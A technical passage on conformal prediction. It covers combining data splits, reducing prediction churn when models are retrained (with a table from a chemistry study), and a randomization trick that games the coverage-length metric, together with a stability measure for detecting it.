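An analyst with one data pool can reduce the effect of any one random split by combining several. Cross-conformal prediction divides the pool into folds and scores each fold with a model trained on the others, so every example serves for both training and calibration. Jackknife+ does the same with each example as its own fold. Multi-split methods repeat split conformal prediction on several random splits, then combine the resulting prediction sets, for example by keeping every label that appears in more than half of them.

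These methods generally have weaker guarantees. Jackknife+ with a 90% target guarantees only 80% average coverage, and cross-conformal prediction guarantees slightly less. Actual coverage is usually much closer to 90%.

If a majority vote combines the sets from different splits, and each set misses the true label with probability at most α, the expected share of sets that miss it is at most α. The vote excludes the label only if at least half of the sets miss it, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most 2α. Running every split at a 5% error rate therefore restores the 90% guarantee, but usually enlarges the sets.

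None of these methods makes two analysts with different data agree exactly. If the model is frozen, the prediction sets from different splits are nested, so a majority vote among an odd number of them gives the same set as the median threshold. That median still varies continuously with the data. Papamichalis and colleagues tested a related idea by averaging ten thresholds, each computed from a random resample of one analyst's calibration data. In three experiments, no pair of analysts got the same predictor, and their sets agreed about as often as they did without averaging.

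Combining splits helps more when two analysts rerun the pipeline on the same data pool. Jackknife+ uses no random split, so it gives the same result each time if training is deterministic. Under the same condition, publishing the split and its seed also makes the result repeatable, and it requires much less training.

### When the model is retrained

RECAL works only if both analysts use the same scores. After a full rerun the models differ, so even identical thresholds can give different prediction sets. Rounding does not solve this problem, so the training has to become more stable.

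Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how often retraining changes a predicted label, which they call cross-sample churn. For each of nine chemistry datasets, they trained small neural networks on bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the same training pool and equal to it in size. Two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples.

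The changed predictions can be concentrated in the rarer class. In a dataset on whether a liver enzyme breaks down a drug, retraining changed 25% of the predictions for drugs the enzyme breaks down and 8% of the predictions for other drugs.

Prastalo and Jablonka compared several remedies. A deep ensemble averages networks that start from different random weights but train on the same sample. Bagging averages networks trained on different bootstrap samples. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks on different bootstrap samples, penalizes them for giving different probabilities to the same example, and averages their predictions. The table shows five of the nine datasets. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in churn compared with a single network.

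| Prediction task | Training examples | Labels changed by retraining | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging with 5 | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury from drugs | 304 | 16.8% | +0.2 | −8.4 | −2.7 |
| Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | 968 | 16.1% | −0.3 | −6.5 | −10.5 |
| Heat stability of porous crystals | 1,251 | 21.8% | −4.6 | −10.5 | −14.1 |
| Entry into the brain | 1,300 | 8.0% | −0.4 | −4.1 | −7.4 |
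| DNA damage (AMES) | 4,658 | 15.2% | −0.5 | −7.2 | −8.3 |

Bagging with five networks reduced churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without lowering accuracy. Twin-bootstrap reduced it by a median of 65%, with less than half the computation, but lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. Its penalty also needs retuning for other kinds of network, since the setting chosen for the small networks cut accuracy by 26 points on a pretrained image classifier.

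The comparison favours bagging and twin-bootstrap because all the bootstrap samples come from the same pool. One bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the pool's distinct examples, two together contain 86%, and five contain 99%. Two bagged predictors are therefore trained on almost the same data, while two deep ensembles are each trained on only one sample's 63%. With enough networks, bagging would give nearly the same predictor every time, even if a newly collected pool would change the predictions considerably. Bagging probably helps with new data too, but this experiment does not show by how much.

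A practitioner can also leave the model unchanged and flag its unstable predictions. After one extra retraining, reviewing the 30% of predictions with the highest estimated churn caught 48% to 83% of the label changes. This kind of review misses predictions that are wrong in the same way after every retraining.

### The same input, a different interval

An analyst who reuses the same model and calibration set can still get different answers for the same input if the method draws new random numbers for each prediction. The standard score in the ImageNet experiment does this to avoid slightly oversized sets. Computing the number from the input instead, so that each input always gets the same one, raised agreement between two calibrations from 65% to 87%.

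Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* how randomness can make a bad method look good. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years", which is right 60% of the time. Bob tells a random 75% of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero". He is also right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.8), and his average interval is 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's four. But a quarter of his answers are worthless, and a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

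They call this the Prejudicial Trick. It returns an empty or single-point interval with probability 1 − p, and otherwise runs an ordinary conformal method with the stricter error rate

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p.

Average coverage is still at least p(1 − α′) = 1 − α. With a 90% target and p = 95%, for example, 5% of inputs get no useful interval and the rest get intervals with 94.7% coverage.

Leaving some intervals empty and using a stricter error rate for the rest shortens the average interval only if the empty intervals reduce the total length by more than the stricter rate increases it. This doesn't happen when the scores are normally distributed. In the main experiments, the method shortened the average interval on nine of ten datasets, by up to 5%. But Min and colleagues had shifted the labels to make the models systematically wrong. If almost every prediction is off by about 20 units, the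 interval has to be about 40 units long at any high coverage level, so the stricter rate barely lengthens the remaining intervals and leaving a few empty lowers the average.

To detect such tricks, they propose interval stability, the variance of an interval's length when the method runs repeatedly on the same input and calibration data:

E[ Var( |C(X)| given X and the calibration data ) ].

The set stability described earlier measures variation between calibration datasets. Interval stability, by contrast, is zero for any deterministic method. A high interval stability value does not prove that a method is illegitimate, because a legitimate method that retrains part of its score on each run had a higher value than the trick on two of the ten datasets.

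The measure would also miss a version of the trick that computes its random number from the input, because each patient would get the same interval every time. About 5% of patients would still get a useless one. Counting empty and single-point intervals would catch this version too. If someone replaced those with very short intervals, checking coverage within the shortest intervals would reveal the problem.
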